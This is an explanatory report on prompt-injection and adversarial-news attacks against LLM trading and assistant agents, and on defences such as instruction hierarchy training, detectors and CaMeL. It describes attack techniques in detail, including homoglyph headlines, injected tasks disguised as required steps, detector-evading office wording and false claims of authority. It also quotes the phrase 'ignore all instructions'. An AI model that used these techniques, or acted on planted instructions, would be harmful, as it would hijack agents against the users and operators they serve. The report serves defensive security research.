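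In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured larger losses from a briefer attack. In their system, a language model only rates headlines, and code combines the ratings with a price forecast to decide on trades. They altered headlines on a single day in a 14-month simulation. One method replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the model failed to match the headline to the stock. The other added a hidden sentence that reversed the headline's meaning. Annual returns fell by up to 17.7 percentage points, although the typical loss was around 3%. The system stayed profitable, so its operators might not have noticed. This attacker has to write or alter the headline, as a rogue editor could. Rizvani and colleagues cite the Emulex fraud as well as the Associated Press hoax as evidence that people do tamper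 with financial news.

### What a filter can learn from one item

Ordinary code can detect both tricks by checking for names that mix alphabets and sentences that the browser doesn't display. A plainly written false report contains no such sign. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that reads one news item in isolation can reliably separate false reports from true ones.

The argument treats a filter as a function D(x) that takes the text x of one item and returns 1 (block) or 0 (allow). Suppose a false report of an arrest and a genuine one have the same wording. D must give both the same answer, because whether the arrest happened isn't a property of the text. In practice reports vary, so what matters is how much the two groups differ in the features that the filter uses. Let P be the distribution of those features among false reports and Q their distribution among genuine ones. For every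 filter,

share of false reports blocked − share of genuine reports blocked ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0, a filter that blocks 90% of false reports also blocks 90% of genuine ones. A trading agent would then miss most of the breaking news it exists to trade on.

The inequality is sound, so the main question is how close P and Q are. Wang and Saxena's evidence for this is indirect. In their wording test, a named source and a sense of urgency made false reports effective, and both are also normal in genuine breaking news. They didn't train a filter on matched sets of true and false reports, and a good one might catch careless fakes. However, an attacker can narrow the gap between P and Q by copying the form of an old genuine report.

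The argument covers only filters that judge a single item with no other information. A system can also check who issued a report, whether independent outlets confirm it, or whether it fits the market data. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent prices and of what followed similar periods in the past, and the share of changed decisions fell from 26.67% to 18.33% (from 16 to 11 out of 60). However, past prices are little help in checking a report of an overnight arrest.

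Requiring confirmation from other outlets could help more, provided the outlets are independent. An attacker can open several accounts, and text that merely claimed sources agreed changed 62% of decisions in the main test. Requiring a company's signed filing would be stricter, but the agent would then also ignore genuine early reports. Wang and Saxena propose both checks but did not test them. They recommend that anyone testing a defence report how often attacks succeed when the defence wrongly blocks a fixed share of genuine news.

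### Several models in a pipeline

Some developers divide a trading decision among several model calls. Wang and Saxena compared three such pipelines with the single agent on eight stocks and attacked each pipeline in 200 runs. The second column of figures corrects for pipelines that would have decided differently even without an attack.

| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's unattacked decision | Changed from the arrangement's own unattacked decision |
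|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts feeding an aggregator, then trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts in debate, then trader | 74% | 84% |

The aggregator weighs the false report against the other analysts' assessments and gives the trader a hedged summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the report to one another over two rounds, and the trader sees what looks like a consensus. The planted story appeared in an intermediate model's output in every run of all three pipelines, so the aggregator design didn't keep it out. That design did better because its trader didn't act on the story. This defence still depends on the model's behaviour, not on limits enforced in code. Wang and Saxena tried an attack written specifically for the debate, but none written to get past the aggregator.

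The low figure may also partly reflect a weak response to all dramatic news, true or false. They put the aggregator pipeline's rate of wrongly blocked news at about zero, but they measured this on ordinary news, which led the pipeline to trade on only one of the eight stocks. They never gave it a genuine report of an arrest, which by their own argument could have the same wording as the false one. Until prices moved, the pipeline would receive identical input in both cases and would presumably ignore the true report just as often.

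*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) compares four arrangements of trading agents under two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker plants web content, and in the other, the attacker tampers with the prompt of one agent inside the system. Wang and Saxena report its conclusion that no arrangement is inherently robust.

A pipeline can also limit damage by trading in small amounts. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the news in two agents' data feeds with fake news for one simulated month. The agent that chose its own tools earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. The pipeline, which ran in fixed stages, earned 5.83% with fake news, and Yan and colleagues conclude that its structure partly buffered the attack. The effect of the fake news on the pipeline is unclear, because they don't report its return with genuine news in the same test, and its unattacked runs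 elsewhere in the study returned about 1%. It did keep its positions small, with its largest holding averaging 13% of the portfolio, compared with 41% for the other agent.

The fixed-stage agent did far worse when Yan and colleagues falsified its record of its own holdings. The record always showed shares left to sell, so the agent kept selling, built up a huge bet on falling prices, and lost 61% of its money as the market rose. This attack requires access to the operator's system. A position limit in code could have stopped the selling early if it used the agent's true holdings.

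### A proposed cap on position changes

Wang and Saxena propose a similar limit for false news, under which no single unconfirmed report can change the portfolio by more than a set fraction. They include a version in their testing software but give no results for it, so the 9% figure is not evidence for a cap.

With $20,000 of buying power and a cap of 10% per purchase, a false report could cause a purchase of at most $2,000, compared with about $16,000 in the replayed campaign. The report would still change the agent's decision, so the attack success rate might hardly change even though the possible loss would fall by seven-eighths. As with the £200 payment cap, the code would also need to keep a running total, because otherwise an attacker who posted every day could cause $16,000 of purchases in eight days.

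The cap would restrict trades on true reports just as much, unless the code could tell which reports were confirmed. Wang and Saxena outline a version in which the permitted trade size grows with a trust score based on market indicators, the company named and agreement between sources. An attacker who can raise that score can raise the cap. A fixed cap avoids this problem but slows the agent's response to true reports.

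A limit on each account also can't prevent many agents from trading on the same report at once, so a single post might still move a market as the 2013 hoax did. Wang and Saxena consider this the larger danger, but they simulated one account at a time and have no estimate of how many agents it would take to move a market. In their earlier survey of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), they also urged developers to enforce loss limits outside the model.

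## Training, prompts and detectors against attackers who adapt

Unlike a false news report, a planted instruction gives the model an order it can disobey. Developers have built many model-side defences to make agents ignore such instructions. Several stop nearly every attack in a published test set, but they do far worse against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps trying.

### How the defences work

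Developers train a model to follow the instruction hierarchy by showing it conversations in which text from different sources conflicts and rewarding answers that follow the more trusted source. StruQ puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow instructions only from the instruction part. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on pairs of answers to the same input, which contains an injected instruction. One answer does the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

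Other defences change what the model reads. *Spotlighting* marks all outside text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text. *Paraphrasing* uses a model to rewrite outside text before the agent sees it. This can break an attack that depends on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase will still contain the attacker's instruction.

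A typical detector is a small language model fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each incoming text, and software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

The detector DataSentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the key doesn't come back, the text has probably redirected the model. Another detector, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON treats the retrieved text as an attack.

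### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

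In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to propose more. In the version for agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new candidates after seeing how earlier ones had done, with up to 800 tries per scenario. Another version used reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

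They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace suites, leaving out Banking because they thought it less realistic for today's agents. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's ready-made template. The search counts as successful on a scenario if it found at least one working attack.

| Added defence | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Template success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini |
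|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but it reduced the agent's useful work by nearly half. The changes to the prompt barely affected useful work, but on Gemini they gave almost no protection. Training was no more effective. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case the team tried.

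The successful attacks varied with the defence. Prompt sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so attackers presented their own task as a step the user's task required. Against StruQ, they imitated system-level text. Against detectors, they wrote in ordinary office language, which a detector can't flag without also flagging a lot of real office email. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had a description of the defence.

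The attacker could use the agent's outputs and the detector's confidence score to guide the search, but someone who plants instructions in a web page normally can't see either. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual convention in security research, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. That is reasonable for a commercial agent, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, but it is a harsher test for a system that a company built for itself and keeps private.

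The defences made attackers work somewhat harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. On 29 scenarios that both human participants and the search attempted, the participants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%.

### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

Let p(x) be the probability that an attack text x succeeds against a given defence. A benchmark with a fixed set A of n attacks reports an average:

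measured rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x) over all x in A

An attacker looks for the x with the highest p(x) among all the texts they could write, including texts outside A. That probability can be close to 1 even when the average of p(x) over A is close to 0.

The average is misleading for GPT-5 Mini. AgentDojo's template never worked on this model, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore get a perfect score if it were tested on GPT-5 Mini with this template.

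The gap is likely to be widest when developers tune and test a defence on the same kinds of attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced spotlighting and tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack. That was a sensible first experiment, but it couldn't show how well spotlighting would work against someone trying to get round it.

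The same caution applies to a newer comparison of defences in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *INFUSE* tested agents on long command-line tasks, with attacks hidden in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. The comparison used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
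| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Labels that show where each text came from | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injection | 14.3% |

Adding a few defensive sentences to the prompt worked better than using dedicated detectors. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are built to spot harmful conversation, and a planted request to edit a settings file doesn't look harmful in that sense. Paraphrasing as a defense increased attack success on two of the five models.

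The instructions looked so effective partly because the attacks were written without them in mind. Their effect on useful work was unpredictable. With the explicit instructions, task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, presumably because the agent stopped getting sidetracked, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

### Attack rates in 2026

The largest recent test with adaptive human attackers is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

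In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer kept the user from noticing. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment requirement. The published success rate therefore understates how often the agent took harmful actions, such as transferring money.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The rates are an upper bound in terms of what an attacker knows, but they average over everyone who entered, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information would do better than the average.

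Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested prepared attacks on a more realistic system in *LivePI* (2026). They installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine, and gave it working email and chat test accounts, along with a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Across 169 cases, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

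These totals include attacks that succeeded because of a fault that has little to do with the models. OpenClaw's software passed messages from any group chat member to the model in the role reserved for the user, so a stranger's request looked like the user's own. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on every model, and they account for most of the 18 successes against Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, the success rate against it would be 1.9%, compared with 20.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 22.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better training might help a little in the group chats, but a programmer could fix the cause by labelling the messages correctly.

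Zhao and colleagues then added a text filter and a set of rules in code that could block a tool call or send it to a person for approval. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex with both in place, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But seven of the rules were written for the resources the attacks targeted, such as the wallet. This result shows that the rules covered the goals in this attack set, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim more general protection.

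Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. As Zhao and colleagues note, the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers adaptive attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents. It also covers ART, a benchmark drawn from an earlier competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of ART is private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the attacks but harder for outsiders to check a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026, so new attacks keep arriving.

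### Why the rates don't line up

These percentages measure different things, so the competition's rates, though the lowest, do not show that adaptive attacks are weaker than prepared ones.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Do attackers adapt? | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, no added defence | Scenarios broken within 800 tries | Yes | 75% to 100% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single attempts | Yes | 0.5% to 8.5% |
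| Zhao and colleagues | Prepared cases | No | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, no added defence | Prepared attacks on compatible tasks | No | 3.2% to 41.9% |

The same model can get very different results in different tests. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 58.1% in one part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), where the attacks included tampering with legal filings. The rate also depends on the scoring method, since the 12.6% came from a language model acting as judge, while automatic checks for concrete damage gave 19.6% on the same runs. Nguyen and colleagues' lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't good evidence of resistance because a spending cap ended many of its runs early.

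The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in their test agent in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. Some of the others might also have failed in a rerun on the original agent, since a model doesn't behave identically every time. Where the attack text appears can matter even more than the software. When Fu and colleagues moved the same text from a stored file to an error message, the success rate on GPT-5.4-mini rose from 8.9% to 93.3%.

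A developer choosing a model can reasonably compare rates within one of these studies, but none of the studies gives the probability that a particular company's agent will be hijacked.

### A 1% success rate over 100 attempts

Even a low rate per attempt adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

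1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.5% rate measured for Claude Opus 4.5, it is about 39%.

The 63% figure relies on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If an attacker sends identical text to the same agent 100 times, the attempts may all fail for the same reason. Targets also differ. Suppose attacks never succeed against half of all agents and succeed 2% of the time against the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent falls to about 43%. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than 63%, as the search did against GPT-5 Mini.

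For a page that many different agents read, like the one with the $5,000 PayPal demand, the expected number of successful attacks matters more, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that the attacks are independent.

### When the wording can't settle it

All of these tests treat a planted instruction as an attack because the researchers planted it, but real messages are full of legitimate instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email reads the same whether or not the head approved the refund, so an agent will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores such claims and pay false ones if it believes them.

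Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by making a false claim about one of these factors that would justify the action if it were true.

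To test detectors, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ only in whether one clause claims that the assistant already has authority to act. They then scored Meta's Prompt Guard detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen email without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59.

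This is a hard test for detectors that look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", because the emails contain none. But even a detector that separated the two versions perfectly couldn't determine from the text alone which emails the agent should act on, because that depends on what the user has asked for.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed this by varying the user's request. In the restrictive prompt, the user asked only for a summary of emails, so the agent should never have sent a reply. In the permissive prompt, the user authorised replies, so the agent should nearly always have sent one. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

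| Model | Restrictive, no claim | Restrictive, claim of authority | Permissive, no claim | Permissive, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority made little difference. Llama's main failure was replying to half of the emails when the user had asked only for a summary, and the version trained to resist prompt injection did this even more often. The training may have taught the model to resist suspicious wording but not to stay within the user's request. The models are closely related and old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer models. In a separate test, though, attacks that adjusted the claimed context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

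From this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. The argument is sound if the message is the agent's only evidence. It doesn't establish how many errors will remain, and the "always" in the paper's title is too strong because other evidence often exists. For example, ordinary software could look up the refund in an approvals system that the sender can't write to.

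The argument also applies to limits in code, since the £200 cap blocks some purchases that the user wants. But the developer can work out in advance which purchases the cap will block, and the wording of a page can't change that.

### Falling rates and the risk that remains

Developers have good evidence that training helps. In Gray Swan's competition, attack success rates within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

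Nguyen and colleagues found that 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions alongside the user's task, as if they were a normal part of the job. Across the competition, general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant link with resistance, and the model's family and training seemed to matter more.

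David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects some risk to remain however much models improve. Attack success rates are falling, but nothing in the results suggests that they will reach zero. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of weaknesses to find. A drop from 8.5% to 0.5% still prevents 16 out of every 17 successful attacks. That may be enough for an agent that only summarises public web pages, but an agent with access to a bank account needs another safeguard for when an attack succeeds.

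Many people who work for the developers appear to agree. The competition paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It calls for defences in the design of the whole system, including designs that keep untrusted text from deciding what the agent does next. Nasr and colleagues left such designs, among them CaMeL, out of their search. Planted text can't change a plan the agent made before reading it, so most of the attacks were bound to fail against them. However, Nasr and colleagues warn that these designs suit fewer tasks and noticeably reduce utility.

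## CaMeL, which fixes the program before untrusted text is read

CaMeL is one of the designs Nasr and colleagues left out of their search. A model plans the user's whole task before any outside text arrives, and ordinary code then carries out the plan and checks each tool call. Google DeepMind published the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Debenedetti also led the work on AgentDojo. CaMeL builds on an idea Simon Willison put forward two years earlier.

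### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a controller. The *privileged model* takes the user's requests and decides which tools to call. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools, because instructions planted in that text could take it over at any time. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores their results.

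Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it in the variable VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model writes an answer containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen.

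The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so instructions hidden in either can't reach it. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only picks from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the output is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

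CaMeL's designers found a flaw that careful programming wouldn't fix. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model gets the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the controller sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged the flaw and said he hadn't known about it.

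### Programs, tags and policies

CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A custom interpreter runs the program. When the task requires reading untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the format of the answer, such as an email address.

The interpreter attaches tags called *capabilities* to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, these record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the standard rule for combining such labels. If z is computed from x and y, then

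- sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines x and y.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. The models can't change the tags or the policies.

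### A tampered address, line by line

For Bob's document, the privileged model might write a program like this simplified one:

```
1  notes    = find_file("latest meeting notes")
2  name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
3  address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes, format=email)
4  document = fetch_file(name)
5  send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
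```

Suppose Eve was also at the meeting, can edit the notes, and has replaced Bob's address with her own. Only the user and Bob may read the document. The company's policies let the agent read any of the user's files, but email a document only to people who can already read it.

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notes | Notes file | User, Bob, Eve | Allowed, reads a file |
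| 2 | The document's name | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Eve | None, no tool call |
| 3 | Eve's address | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Eve | None, no tool call |
| 4 | The document | Company drive, plus the sources of its name | User, Bob | Allowed, reads a file |
| 5 | The email | | | Denied, Eve isn't a reader of the document |

The call stops at line 5. At line 3, the quarantined model correctly copied the address from the notes. This is a false-data attack, so training the model to ignore orders wouldn't have helped.

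If nobody had tampered with the notes, line 5 would send the document to Bob without asking the user, because Bob is one of its readers. Willison's illustration uses a different rule, under which the agent may email only a trusted recipient. An address taken from the notes is untrusted even when it is correct, so the agent would have to ask the user unless Bob's address was already on an approved list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a small formal language, also treats such an address as untrusted after the quarantined model has extracted it.

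Eve could change the document's name instead. If she substitutes another file that Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the email to be sent, and Bob receives the wrong document. The tags show that the name came from the notes, but the policy doesn't restrict who may choose the document.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee. A *control-flow plan* is a program written in advance that, given the results of its tool calls, determines which tools run and in what order. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it always follows a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Planted text can affect which branch of an "if" statement the program takes, but it can't add a branch. An agent is *CaMeL-secure* under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and enforces those policies on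 every tool call.

With no policies, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity. Eve's attack would then succeed, because the program would still run exactly as written.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes text from a hostile website into the request, the privileged model reads that text directly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, but this means relying on a detector again, with the weaknesses that adaptive attackers exploit.

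Tallam and Miller also wanted a machine-checked proof that secret data can't affect public outputs except through approved channels. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a noninterference theorem of this kind for its formal language. The theorem doesn't rule out bugs in CaMeL's interpreter.

### Results on AgentDojo

In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's designers say their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. They are referring to security, since CaMeL doesn't complete all of the benchmark's tasks. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67% and attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted input as equally risky. They don't give a rate for the same agent without CaMeL, so the 67% doesn't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this type lower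 task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to systems of several agents. Across five models, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. These runs used no policies, so the drop came from fixing the programs in advance.

When Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL on 15 mostly small open-weight models, it used 93.7 thousand tokens per task, compared with 28.0 thousand for an undefended agent. Some of those tokens went to repairing programs that wouldn't run, so a model that writes better code should need fewer. Tallam and Miller also warn that the user could wait more than ten seconds if the quarantined model has to process ten emails one after another. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and handling several texts in one call.

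CaMeL's designers expect that a small, cheap model could avoid some of the cost by doing the quarantined work, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. If that model ran on the user's own computer, the company hosting the privileged model would never receive the user's emails.

### False answers and side channels

CaMeL restricts actions but doesn't check whether text is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't change the recipient but can change the message in any way. A hostile email can also make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. Tallam and Miller worry that a summary could pass a planted instruction on to the user, who then follows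 it. They propose having another model scan answers before the user sees them.

Information can also leak through *side channels*, meaning signals other than the content of a tool call. If a program visits a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though no visit sends anything confidential. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run, and the program's running time can reveal more. Tallam and Miller recommend capping loops whose length depends on confidential data and making success and failure take the same time.

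Costa and colleagues explain why designers accept some of this leakage. Closing every indirect route would essentially require an agent that had read anything secret to stop making any call an outsider could observe. Their system, FIDES, guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*, which prevents the agent from sending secret data directly but allows an observer to learn something from its choice of tools.

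### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the steps depend on items it isn't allowed to read. It can, however, write a program that checks for a meeting request and adds a calendar entry if there is one, because both outcomes are predictable.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether a fixed sequence of tool calls and a fixed final answer would work whatever the data contained. Their percentages imply that 20 of the 97 tasks fail this test, including 7 of the 16 in Banking and 9 of the 21 in Slack. Some of the 20 may need only a branch that a planner could write in advance. Others require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make an agent do.

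### Writing policies and approving actions

The CaMeL paper states in its discussion of limits that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved", and it lists writing and maintaining policies as a major drawback. A company with hundreds of tools needs a policy for each, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules as a result. They recommend a dedicated policy language with shared modules, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" exists in one place. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies, since he still hadn't fully worked out Amazon's system for cloud permissions after two decades in application security.

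When a policy denies a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users who are asked too often may start approving everything, an objection Willison had made to approval prompts in 2023. A user who approved without reading would let Eve's email through at line 5.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that good policies can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when a call breaks a policy. They measure this with TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals. In their view, earlier studies exaggerated how much these defences reduce task completion, because they compared a protected agent at k = 0 with an unprotected one that could act as if it had unlimited approvals.

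Their agent, Prudentia, knows the policies when it plans and can ask the user to endorse a whole document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing systems. However, the tests contained no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. Endorsing an email that contains a planted instruction would make that instruction trusted too, so the user needs to check more carefully before endorsing a whole email than before approving a single job.

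### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call it governs. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks an approval step, CaMeL may not detect this until after a long and expensive investigation of an alert.

*CaMeLoT* translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path, to test it before any tool runs. The approval rule becomes

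Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

The checker can also enforce a rule that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. CaMeL can't naturally express this rule because its policies apply to one call at a time. If the program fails the check, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

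The checker can apply rules that depend on actual values only once the program is running. Before line 1 of the example runs, it can determine that the address will come from the notes, but not whether it will be Bob's or Eve's. A rule against emailing extracted addresses would therefore reject the program even if the notes were genuine.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, found that a system of agents can be unprotected even when each agent is protected separately. They built an orchestrator that delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent, and ran CaMeL on all three without any policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

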